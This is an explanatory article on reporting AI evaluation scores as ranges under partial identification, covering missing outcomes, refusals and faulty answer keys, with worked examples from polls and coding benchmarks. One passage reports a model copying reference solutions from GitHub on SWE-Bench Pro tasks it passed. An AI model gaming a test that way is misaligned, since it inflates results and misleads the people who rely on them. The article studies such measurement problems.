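# Reporting AI evaluation results as feasible sets rather than single scores

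## What a feasible set is and how it differs from a margin of error

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a feasible set is the collection of all results consistent with the observed data and stated assumptions. Most evaluations instead report one number, such as a score of 80%. Often the data fit several other numbers equally well, because some answers went ungraded, the answer key contains errors, the graders make mistakes, or people draw conclusions about more than the test covers. Economists faced the same problem in surveys and labour statistics, and since about 1990 they have developed methods, known as partial identification, that report every number that could be true instead of just one.

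A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items. The answer key holds the answer recorded as correct for each item (for a programming task, the tests that working code has to pass). A grader, which may be a person, a short program or another language model, decides whether an output is correct. Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance on such tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define precisely, and in advance, what they want to measure. It does not cover how to interpret the results, which is the stage where feasible sets apply.

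Statisticians call the quantity that an evaluator wants to learn the estimand. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two estimands that are usually reported as the same score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimates of the two were similar but their uncertainty differed. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

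### One disputed answer

Suppose a model takes a ten-question test. It answers seven questions correctly and two incorrectly, and nobody disputes the key for those nine. On the tenth question, the key lists B, the model chose C, and specialists disagree over which is right. We want to measure the share of the ten questions that the model really answered correctly, whatever the key lists. This accuracy is 70% if B is right and 80% if C is right. The test results give no evidence for either answer, so the feasible set is {70%, 80%}.

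The set does not include the midpoint, 75%, because the model's answer to the disputed multiple-choice question is either right or wrong. (On a large test, the feasible values lie so close together that an interval describes them well enough.) Dropping the tenth question does not help either. The result, seven out of nine or 78%, is exact, but it measures a different estimand, accuracy on undisputed questions, and accuracy on all ten cannot be 78%. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) criticizes the same practice in his own field, where researchers who know they cannot credibly estimate the quantity that matters for a policy often switch to one they can estimate.

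Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, explains that analysts define identification by imagining an infinitely large sample and asking what would still be unknown. A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with the assumptions, would leave only one possible value. It is partially identified if they would leave more than one value but rule out some of the logically possible ones. Econometricians call the remaining values the identified set, which is what "feasible set" means here. If one question in ten has a disputed answer key and no one can settle the disputes, a million more questions will not point-identify the model's accuracy.

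The limits of a feasible set are sharp bounds when they are the tightest that the data and assumptions justify, so that each limit could itself be the true value. "Between 50% and 90%" is a true description of the ten-question result, but it is not sharp. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) calls a wider set like this an outer region. Outer regions are often much easier to compute, and sometimes they are enough, as when someone only needs to know that the model beats 40%. But they waste information, which makes it harder to notice when an assumption is false.

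### Why a narrow interval can mislead

Benchmark scores do sometimes come with a margin of error. It describes sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the estimated quantity in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the sampling, and the margin of error is half its width. For a share *p* among *n* items the usual formula is

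1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Scored by the recorded key, the model gets 70% on the ten-question test, with a margin of error of about 28 points (the formula is rough for so few items). Now suppose the test had 10,000 questions in the same proportions: 7,000 right, 2,000 wrong and 1,000 where the model's answer and the key are in dispute. The margin would fall to 0.9 points, giving a confidence interval of 69.1% to 70.9%, but the feasible set would still run from 70% to 80%. The confidence interval is correct for how often the model agrees with the recorded key, but it excludes nine-tenths of the possible values for how often the model is right.

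NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, but an error in the answer key affects the intervals for both, because both are calculated from the graded results. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions.

In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished statistical inference from identification. Statistical inference deals with the variability of finite samples, while identification concerns what one could learn even with full knowledge of the distribution the observations come from. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, adds that identification problems call for better data, and that more data of the same kind will not resolve them.

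Election polls supply a vivid real case. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, went back to a New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 registered voters from the summer of 2024. Among respondents who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, and the standard formula puts the margin of sampling error at 2.5 points. But the pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters to find those respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. Write *q* for Trump's unknown support among the people who did not respond. His support among all voters is then a weighted average of the two groups:

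0.544 × 0.014 + *q* × 0.986.

If we assume nothing about *q*, it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the result lies between 0.8% and 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski express this as 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. Interviewing more people at the same response rate would not narrow this range.

A valid confidence interval has to reflect this kind of ignorance. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for language models that sort items into two classes when nobody knows the true classes. Suppose an analyst assumes nothing about how the models' labels relate to the truth and wants an interval for the share of items that truly belong to one class. Any procedure with 95% coverage must then return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least nine times in ten. Anyone who reports a narrow interval in such a setting has made an assumption, and readers need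 to know what it is.

### From Frisch to Manski

Bounds of this kind go back about a century. Molinari finds an early example in work by the statistician Corrado Gini from 1921, but the first well-known one is by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, in 1934. Frisch wanted the slope β of the line relating two quantities when the available figures for both, *x* and *y*, contain random errors. An ordinary regression of *y* on *x* gives a slope that is too shallow, because the errors in *x* dilute the relationship. Running the regression the other way round and inverting it gives a slope that is too steep. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true quantities, and the relationship is positive, then

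cov(*x*, *y*)/var(*x*) ≤ β ≤ var(*y*)/cov(*x*, *y*).

Frisch called this interval, which is a sharp feasible set, the "possibility set". According to Tamer, Frisch also saw that the observed correlations give no basis for choosing either limit or any number between them, and that a definite conclusion is justified only when the limits are close together.

Ten years later Jacob Marschak and William Andrews studied how firms turn inputs into output. They could not pin down the two coefficients they wanted, but they used economic theory to rule values out. If firms maximise profits under perfect competition, the pair must lie inside a certain triangle. A further assumption, about how much more efficient the best firm could be than the worst, shrank the region again. Marc Nerlove, reviewing this work in 1965, put "Partial-Identification" in a chapter title but called the lack of unique estimates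 the approach's "fundamental defect". Statisticians were no more receptive. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey had suggested worst-case calculations for survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran later played the suggestion down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

The idea sat largely unused until Manski took it up in papers of 1989 and 1990 on missing outcomes, including those no survey can record, such as what would have happened to people under a treatment they did not receive. Manski first worked out the bounds that the data imply without any assumption about the missing outcomes, then added assumptions to tighten them. The name "partial identification" came into common use in the early 2000s. According to Manski, the subject is now mainstream in econometrics but still on the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science, which may partly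 explain why AI evaluators seldom use it.

### What assumptions buy, and what they cost

The poll shows how assumptions narrow the feasible set. The interval from 0.8% to 99.4% is a starting point, because nobody believes that the voters who did not pick up the phone might all support the same candidate. Dominitz and Manski then consider stronger assumptions. One rests on survey evidence that about two-thirds of registered voters identify with a party and split evenly between the two. Another reflects the suspicion that supporters of a candidate who is behind, in this case Biden, are less willing to answer. Their formulas give the following sets, which do not account for sampling error.

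| Assumption about voters who did not respond | Feasible support for Trump |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 99.4% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 30.3% to 69.8% |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents' support, and no higher | 44.5% to 54.4% |
| Their support for Trump equals that of respondents | 54.4% |

Trump leads only in the last row. The other rows all include 50%, so the lead in this poll came from assuming that people who do not answer pollsters vote like people who do. Weighting the sample by age, sex or education still relies on that assumption within each group.

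Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" describes the trade-off: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The table shows why, since each assumption, given what respondents said, implies the one above it. Anyone who accepts the fourth must accept the other three, but many people could accept the second and not the fourth. The law does not provide a way to measure credibility, and Manski acknowledges that the term is hard to define. He found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* explains "credible" by "believable" and "believable" by "credible". Two analysts may therefore stop at different rows, but both can see which assumption they disagree about.

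When researchers go straight to the last row and report the result as fact, they show what Manski calls incredible certitude. Their predictions or estimates are exact but rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data, so the certainty is not believable. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) takes the US Congressional Budget Office as a leading example. In 2010 the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that the health-care reform known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave no measure of uncertainty, although the figure depended on how millions of people and firms would react to the law.

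Manski calls this variety conventional certitude, a number that people generally accept as true although it may not be. A leaderboard that lists the ten-question result as 70% would be a small example. If a second laboratory scored the same answers with a corrected key and published 80%, the two scores would be what he calls dueling certitudes, contradictory results from different assumptions. Wishful extrapolation is the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding beyond the data, and an obvious counterpart is a claim about performance at work based on a test score. His list also includes assumptions chosen to reach a predetermined conclusion, errors of logic, and premature or exaggerated public reporting. He attributes much of this to incentives.

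### A recipe in four steps

The calculation of a feasible set follows the same order whatever the source of the trouble.

1. Name the estimand.
2. List what the evaluators did not observe.
3. State the assumptions about those unknowns.
4. Compute the smallest and the largest value of the estimand that the data and the assumptions allow.

For the ten-question test, the estimand is true accuracy on all ten questions, and the unknown is the right answer to the tenth. The assumptions are that this answer is either B or C, that the answer key is correct for the other nine questions, and that the grader applied it without error. A completion is one way of filling in the unknowns. This test has two completions, which give accuracies of 70% and 80%.

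Suppose a reader doubts the second assumption and thinks one of the other nine keys might also be wrong, though nobody knows which. In the worst completion, the model loses one of its seven correct answers and the dispute is resolved against it, so it scores 60%. In the best, one of its wrong answers becomes correct and the dispute is resolved in its favour, so it scores 90%. If the specialists instead come to agree on C, and the reader trusts both them and the other keys, the only feasible score is 80%. Molinari recommends reporting such results in sequence, from the data alone to the strongest assumptions, so that readers can see what each assumption contributes.

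Assumptions that connect several sets of data need a little more care in the last step. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put patients' probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume the true probability is the same for all three, it must lie in every interval, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The two wider intervals set these limits, and the narrowest has no effect on them. If the third interval had started at 0.65, no value would have fitted all three, and the data would have refuted the assumption of equal survival.

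## Refusals, crashes and other missing outcomes

An outcome is missing when an evaluator has given the model an item but has no verdict on whether the model succeeded. The model may have refused, the software around it may have crashed halfway, or a language model acting as grader may have replied without giving a grade. A grader that returns the wrong verdict is a different problem. The share of outcomes lost this way varies widely. In *ManagerBench* (2025), where models must choose option A or option B in dilemmas that set safety against practical goals, most models gave some other response on fewer than 5% of items. Google's Gemini did so on 0.2%, but a version with a limit on its thinking did so on 44.5%.

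### How the missing share sets the bounds

Let *m* be the share of outcomes that are missing, *a* the model's accuracy on the items with observed outcomes, and *q* its accuracy on the missing ones. By the law of total probability, accuracy on all the items is

*a* × (1 − *m*) + *q* × *m*.

This is the weighted average from the election poll, with missing outcomes in place of voters who did not respond. We can compute everything in it from the data except *q*. If *q* is 0, every missing outcome counts as wrong, and overall accuracy is *a* × (1 − *m*). If *q* is 1, every missing outcome counts as right, and accuracy is higher by *m*. The feasible set is therefore as wide as the share of missing outcomes, however well the model did on the other items. Molinari explains that econometricians call these limits worst-case bounds because they involve no assumptions and so give the widest range consistent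 with the data. They are also sharp, since either extreme could be the true accuracy.

Take a test of 1,000 items on which the model gets 800 right and 100 wrong, with 100 outcomes missing. Accuracy on all 1,000 is

0.8 + 0.1 × *q*,

so the feasible set runs from 80% to 90%. The formula also works backwards. Anyone who says that the model's accuracy is above 85% is saying that it would have got more than half of the missing items right, and can be asked why.

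As in the poll, modest assumptions about *q* narrow the set. A reader who thinks that the missing items were at least as hard as the others can cap *q* at the accuracy on the observed items, 88.9%, which gives a set from 80% to 88.9%. One who would put *q* between 50% and 90% gets 85% to 89%. (A Bayesian would go further and give *q* a probability distribution.)

### Dropping the items or scoring them as failures

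Most evaluators publish one number. They usually either drop the missing items and report 88.9% (800 out of 900) or score them as failures and report 80% (800 out of 1,000).

Dropping the items amounts to setting *q* to 88.9%, as if the model would have done exactly as well on the missing items as on the rest. This treats the outcomes as what statisticians call missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible for data that come from observing a population. He sees scientific consensus for it only in an ideal randomized experiment, where a lottery decides which outcomes the researcher will not see. An evaluator who can grade only 900 of 1,000 outputs, and picks the 900 by lottery, is in the same position and can safely report 88.9%. A network outage that hits items regardless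 of their content nearly satisfies the assumption, but a time limit does not, because hard items take longer.

Refusals are even less random, since models refuse some subjects far more often than others, but the literature is not consistent about them. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals with slow connections and rate limits as causes of responses missing completely at random, then gives items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of responses missing *not* at random.

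Scoring the missing items as failures changes the estimand. The 80% is now the exact rate of end-to-end success, the share of items on which the whole system delivered a right answer, rather than an estimate of how many items the model can solve or a lower bound on that number. This may well be the number that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the system, because a refusal is no more use to a customer than a mistake. *ManagerBench* similarly treats non-answers as errors, because a safe option is always available and a model that picks neither option has failed to resolve the dilemma.

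An end-to-end score is misleading when people read it as a measure of knowledge. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that changing the date stated in a model's instructions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The worst losses came from refusals, some of which mentioned the date or the model's supposed cutoff year. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 11 of the 18 responses that flipped contained no answer letter, but the scoring program recorded them as wrong. Anyone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the model had forgotten things. The paper recommends reporting refusal rates alongside accuracy, and readers need only those two figures to work out the bounds.

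End-to-end scoring also requires that the system under test caused the failures. Suppose the 100 missing outcomes are 60 refusals, 30 crashes of the evaluator's server and 10 grades that the scoring program could not read. The refusals are failures of the system, so they count as known failures for end-to-end success. The other 40 outcomes remain missing, because the system might have succeeded on all of them. The feasible set for end-to-end success is then 80% to 84%, while the feasible set for the share of items the model can solve is still 80% to 90%.

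The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, also distinguishes failures in the model's output from failures in scoring. A refusal or an answer in the wrong format counts as zero. If the scoring code crashes or the grader's verdict is unreadable, the item is excluded from the calculation. The policy's worked example has four items: one right, one wrong, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, but the feasible set for all four items is 0.25 to 0.75.

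The rules are sensible, but the published score can hide how much is missing. If a model attempts an item twice and the grader returns a readable verdict on only one attempt, marking it correct, Inspect's default averaging gives the item full marks and the count of unscored items stays at zero. The score also depends on how Inspect is set to handle refusals. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error by default, and scores whatever the model produced. One option turns refusals into errors, which are excluded from the score. If all 100 missing outcomes in the example were refusals, turning on that option would raise the score from 80% to 88.9% for the same responses, provided the run tolerates that many errors.

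Some evaluators report more than one treatment. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. They gave zero to missing and unassessable responses, then rescored the models that often produced nothing, using only the responses that could be assessed. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals and unreadable outputs, reports how many there were, and as a check replaces each with the most common response to that item. Reporting several treatments is much better than reporting a bare score, but it samples only a few points from the feasible set and doesn't find its limits. In the 1,000-item example, the two treatments in *The LALA Benchmark* would give 80% and 88.9%, and a reader might assume that no higher score was possible.

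Whether the lower or upper bound is the cautious one depends on the test. If the items measure a dangerous ability, counting refusals as failures gives the most reassuring result, but somebody may find a way around the refusals, so the upper bound matters more.

### A judge that declined a quarter of its cases

Refusals cause a subtler problem when the model under test is a grader. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other models' output, to see whether a judge gives the same verdict when a request is reworded. In the relevance task, one of four, the judge picks which of two passages from a medical collection on COVID-19 better answers a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, although all three received identical prompts.

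Bellibatlu and colleagues count refusals separately from malformed output, meaning a completed response that contains no usable verdict. In 1,000 of Sonnet's relevance calls, there were 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. Counting the refusals as malformed would put Sonnet's format failure rate at 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the calls it attempted. The mistake is easy to make because each provider flags refusals with its own code, and a program that checks for only one provider's code will miss refusals from the others.

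Bellibatlu and colleagues score each judge by the share of request pairs, identical except for wording, on which its two verdicts agree. They count a malformed response as disagreement but exclude any pair with a refusal, because a refusal leaves no verdict to compare. These exclusions mean the three judges are scored on different items, so they recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates moved by less than one percentage point.

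Restricting every judge to the same surviving items does not solve the problem, because rewording a request can change whether the judge answers, which makes refusal one of the effects under study. The pairs that drop out may be the ones on which wording matters most. The paper therefore adds worst-case bounds, which put Sonnet's agreement on relevance between 48.6% and 74.6%. The bounds are 26 points apart because 130 of the 500 pairs are unresolved, as the formula predicts.

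An interval that wide reveals almost nothing about the effect of wording, given that rewording reduced the judges' agreement by an average of 3.4 points on this task. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge the width but "would still rather show it than quote a point estimate" that depends on an assumption nobody can check. They also leave Sonnet's relevance result out of their claims about which tasks are most sensitive, because refusals and malformed output dominate it.

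### Missing labels and metrics other than accuracy

Sometimes evaluators have the model's output but not the correct answer. For example, a bank's fraud detector flags a payment today, but the bank may take months to find out whether it was fraudulent. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, study this problem for binary classifiers. They find the best case by filling in every missing label to match the classifier's decision, and the worst case by filling in the opposite label.

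For accuracy, this gives the same bounds as before, but other metrics can behave very differently. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, recall is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a fraud detector checked 1,000 payments, 900 of which have known labels. Among those 900, it caught 40 frauds, missed 10, raised 20 false alarms and correctly passed 830 honest payments. It flagged 10 of the 100 unlabeled payments and passed the other 90.

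| Metric | Labelled payments only | Feasible set for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 87.0% to 97.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 57.1% to 71.4% |
| F1 score | 72.7% | 38.1% to 76.9% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 28.6% to 83.3% |

Although only a tenth of the labels are missing, the set for recall is 55 points wide. Frauds are rare, so if the 90 unlabelled payments that the detector passed were all fraudulent, they would far outnumber the frauds it is known to have caught. The bank could therefore narrow the set most by investigating those 90 payments. If all of them proved legitimate, recall would lie between 80% and 83.3%, even with the other ten labels missing.

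The fill-in rule gives the true extremes for all four of these metrics, but it can fail for ROC-AUC, which Dervovic and Cashmore also include. ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a fraud scores 0.9, two honest payments score 0.7 and 0.1, and an unlabelled payment scores 0.6, which is above the detector's cut-off of 0.5. If the unlabelled payment is a fraud, as the detector decided, ROC-AUC is 75%. If it is honest, ROC-AUC is 100%, so the optimistic completion gives the lower value. A safe method is to try every completion, but the number of completions doubles with each missing label. Dervovic and Cashmore put the practical limit at about 15 missing labels, which have 32,768 completions.

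They find the bounds "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner", much as Cochran did with survey nonresponse, and propose multiple imputation instead. A second model estimates the probability that each missing label is positive. The computer then draws the missing labels at random according to those probabilities and calculates the metric, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of plausible values.

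Multiple imputation works well if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the items given a 20% chance of being positive really are positive. Dervovic and Cashmore tested the method on six public data sets by hiding known labels. With 30% of labels hidden at random, the centre of the distribution for accuracy differed from the true figure by about 0.8 points on average. Dropping the unlabelled items gave an average error of 1.2 points, and treating every missing label as a coin toss gave about 7.5. All the methods did worse when the hidden labels were deliberately unrepresentative. Multiple imputation was still better on most metrics, but dropping the items now did better for recall. When most of the hidden labels were negative, the calibrated probabilities overestimated how many were positive, because they came from data without that imbalance.

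Extending calibration from labelled items to unlabelled ones therefore requires an assumption, and a narrow distribution is only as believable as that assumption. An evaluator can report both the bounds and the distribution. The recall bounds in the table would show the bank what it knows without the second model, and the distribution would show how much of its confidence comes from trusting that model.

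### Adding sampling error

The set from 80% to 90% is for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these 1,000 items. For generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the population from which the items were randomly sampled, both limits are estimates with sampling errors. The lower limit, the share of items known to be right, has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points. The upper limit, the share not known to be wrong, has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 points.

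Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that "95% confidence" can have two meanings here. One is that the interval covers the whole feasible set in 95% of samples. Such an interval fails if either end of the set falls outside it, so the analyst allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and uses the usual critical value (the number of standard errors by which to extend each end) of 1.96. The interval runs from 80 − 1.96 × 1.26 to 90 + 1.96 × 0.95, or about 77.5% to 91.9%.

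Alternatively, the analyst may want the interval to cover the true accuracy, rather than the whole set, in 95% of samples. The true accuracy cannot be close to both ends of a ten-point set at once. If it is 80%, the interval will miss it only by starting too high, because the upper end is about ten standard errors away. The analyst can therefore allow the full 5% chance of error at each end, which lowers the critical value to 1.645 and gives an interval of about 77.9% to 91.6%. Any interval that covers the whole set also covers the true value, so the wider one is safe for both purposes. Imbens and Manski say the choice depends on the application, and in this example it moves each end by less than half a point.

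The shortcut breaks down when very little is missing. As the set shrinks to a point, the true value comes close to both ends together, and an interval based on 1.645 covers it in only 90% of samples. It would even be shorter than the ordinary confidence interval for complete data, as though losing a few outcomes had made the evaluator better informed. Imbens and Manski fix this by choosing the critical value *C* to satisfy

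Φ(*C* + √*N* × Δ/σ) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95,

where *N* is the number of items, Δ is the width of the set, Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and σ is the larger of the two limits' standard errors multiplied by √*N* (0.4 here). With 100 outcomes missing, the first term is practically 1 and *C* is 1.645. With 5 missing and 195 wrong, *C* is about 1.80, and with none missing it is 1.96.

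Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result requires the estimate of the set's width to be exceptionally precise when the true width is close to zero, a condition that had gone unnoticed. Missing outcomes meet this condition, because when almost none are missing, the missing share varies very little from one sample to the next. The condition limits the method's use for other kinds of feasible set.

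If the test had 100,000 items, with the same shares right, wrong and missing, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, and both kinds of interval would run from about 79.8% to 90.2%. Almost all of that width would come from the 10,000 missing outcomes. An evaluator who dropped those items would report a 95% interval of 88.7% to 89.1%.

Rerunning the failed items may recover some of the outcomes, but UK AISI warns that retries can distort results. If a bug affects only certain kinds of item, those items get more attempts and so more chances to succeed. People can grade a random sample of the outputs that the automatic grader could not score, but refusals leave them nothing to grade. If all 10,000 missing outcomes were ungraded outputs, and human graders found half of a random 400 to be right, *q* would be 50% with a margin of error of about 5 points. Because the missing items are only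 a tenth of the test, overall accuracy would be 85%, plus or minus about half a point.

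## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Evaluators can see which outcomes are missing, but the results do not show which verdicts are false. A multiple-choice key may list the wrong option. Programming benchmarks use tests instead of a key, and a strict test can reject code that works, while a weak test can accept code that does not. These false verdicts count towards the score like any others.

### What a number of errors implies

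Suppose a model passes *k* of *n* items and at most *m* of the scores are wrong. At worst, all *m* errors are false passes, and at best they are all false failures. The corrected accuracy therefore lies between

(*k* − *m*)/*n* and (*k* + *m*)/*n*,

cut off at 0 and 1. With 800 passes on 1,000 items and at most 50 wrong scores, the feasible set runs from 75% to 85%. That is twice as wide as the set for 50 missing outcomes, because an error could be hiding among the passes or among the failures.

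In the formula, *m* is the number of incorrectly scored items, and a wrong key doesn't always produce one. If the key lists B, the right answer is C and the model chose D, correcting the key leaves the score unchanged. The number of wrong keys is therefore a safe value for *m*, but often too large.

The formula works with an assumed value of *m* as well as a measured one. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks, then checked which trends would hold if up to 5% of the labels in each period were wrong, a rate Wang describes as hypothetical. The share of papers that test agents (systems that use tools or act in an environment) rose from 9.0% in early 2024 to 28.3% in early 2026. With 5% of the labels wrong in both periods, it would still have risen from at most 14.0% to at least 23.3%. Some smaller changes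 could have gone in the opposite direction.

An audit often produces a list of broken items, which evaluators then discard. The estimand becomes accuracy on the other *n* − *b* items, where *b* is the number discarded. A reader who has only the total score does not know how many of the *k* passes were on discarded items. As many as *b* of them could have been, or none, so accuracy on the rest lies between

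max(0, *k* − *b*)/(*n* − *b*) and min(*k*, *n* − *b*)/(*n* − *b*).

The table applies both formulas to the model with 800 passes on 1,000 items.

| What the evaluator knows | Accuracy on | Feasible set |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 scores are wrong | all 1,000 items | 75.0% to 85.0% |
| At most 50 are wrong, all false failures | all 1,000 items | 80.0% to 85.0% |
| At most 50 are wrong, all false passes | all 1,000 items | 75.0% to 80.0% |
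| Which 50 items are broken, but not the model's results on them | the other 950 | 78.9% to 84.2% |
| Which 50 items are broken, and that the model passed 20 of them | the other 950 | 82.1% |
| Which 50 items are broken, and that the model passed 20 of them | all 1,000 items | 78.0% to 83.0% |

Knowing the direction of the errors halves the width of the feasible set. If we want accuracy only on the other 950 items, knowing the model's result on each broken item reduces the width to zero. In the last row, we count the 50 broken items as missing outcomes because we know which ones they are but their verdicts are worthless.

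Knowing the exact number of scoring errors, rather than only a maximum, helps mainly when the errors outnumber the failures. If a model passes 950 of 1,000 items and exactly 80 scores are wrong, at most 50 of the errors can be false failures. At least 30 passes must then be false, so accuracy cannot exceed 97%.

### SWE-Bench Pro: 200 or 249 broken tasks

SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a software repository and a description of a change to make, and grades the resulting code with hidden tests. The highest pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, with five reviewing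 each task, judged 249 broken.

The two pass rates correspond to 587 and 170 passed tasks. The rates do not show how many of those passes were on broken tasks, so the formula for discarded items applies.

| Tasks judged broken | Sound tasks left | Pass rate of 80.3% becomes | Pass rate of 23.3% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agent-assisted review) | 531 | 72.9% to 100% | 0% to 32.0% |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 70.1% to 100% | 0% to 35.3% |

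The upper limit is 100% because the best model failed only 144 tasks, fewer than either review judged broken. All of its failures could therefore be the benchmark's fault, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model had room to improve. But even if the errors fell in the least favourable way for both models, the pass rate on sound tasks rose by about 41 points using the shorter list of broken tasks and 35 using the longer one. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which makes sense for telling the leading models apart, but the old scores are still good evidence that models improved a great deal in those eight months.

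The audit also recorded what was wrong with each task, which shows the likely direction of the errors. Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The other main faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omit something the tests require, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. These tend to make good work fail. The agent-assisted review identified low-coverage tests as the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), while the engineers identified them as the main fault in 69 (9.4%).

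Suppose that low-coverage tests cause only false passes and the other faults cause only false failures. We can then keep all 731 tasks and bound the share that the model really solved. On the shorter list, at most 30 of the best model's 587 passes are false, so it solved at least 76.2% of the tasks. Without this assumption, all 200 broken tasks could be false passes, and the lower limit would be 52.9%. On the engineers' list, the assumption raises the lower limit from 46.2% to 70.9%. The upper limit stays at 100% because there are enough strict tests and bad prompts to explain all 144 failures. For the earlier model, the shorter list gives a range of 19.2% to 46.5%, instead of 0% to 50.6%.

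The assumption about direction is plausible but could be wrong. The engineers often gave a task several labels, and a task can have one test that is too strict and another that checks too little. Passes can also be false for reasons unrelated to the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and still passed only 237 of them once the evaluators blocked the site.

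All of these sets also assume that the unflagged tasks are sound. The 445 tasks that the filter let through got no deeper review, and there is some reason to doubt them. Dan and colleagues, who revised the benchmark for Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. If all 480 were broken, the best score would become 42.6% to 100% and the earlier one 0% to 67.7%, and the claim of progress would fail. (It fails once 417 tasks are broken, the difference between the two models' passes.)

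But 480 is too high a count of broken tasks. The only specific change to 223 of them was to grading files, such as a script that now runs just the relevant tests. Fifteen edits fixed no defect. Leaked solutions, contradictions, unstated requirements and insufficient tests account for 212 tasks, which is close to both of OpenAI's figures.

The revision also suggests where in the set the true score lay. In one task, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder as a fallback. Models followed this and returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No earlier system had solved this task, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared did so once the instructions mentioned dropping the suffix. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. The set of tasks is different, and clearer instructions may have made some of them easier, but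 the score suggests that many of the earlier failures were false.

### Why the error rate among failures does not apply to the whole test

SWE-bench Verified is an older benchmark of 500 programming tasks, which people had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict; in 18.8%, they checked for things the description never mentioned; and 5.1% had other problems. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

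OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are broken. If we assume nothing about the 362 tasks outside the audit, the share could be anything from 16.4% to 88.8%. The 59.4% rate among the 138 audited tasks should not be applied to all 500, which would give 297 broken tasks. OpenAI chose those 138 because a model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct code can cause repeated failures.

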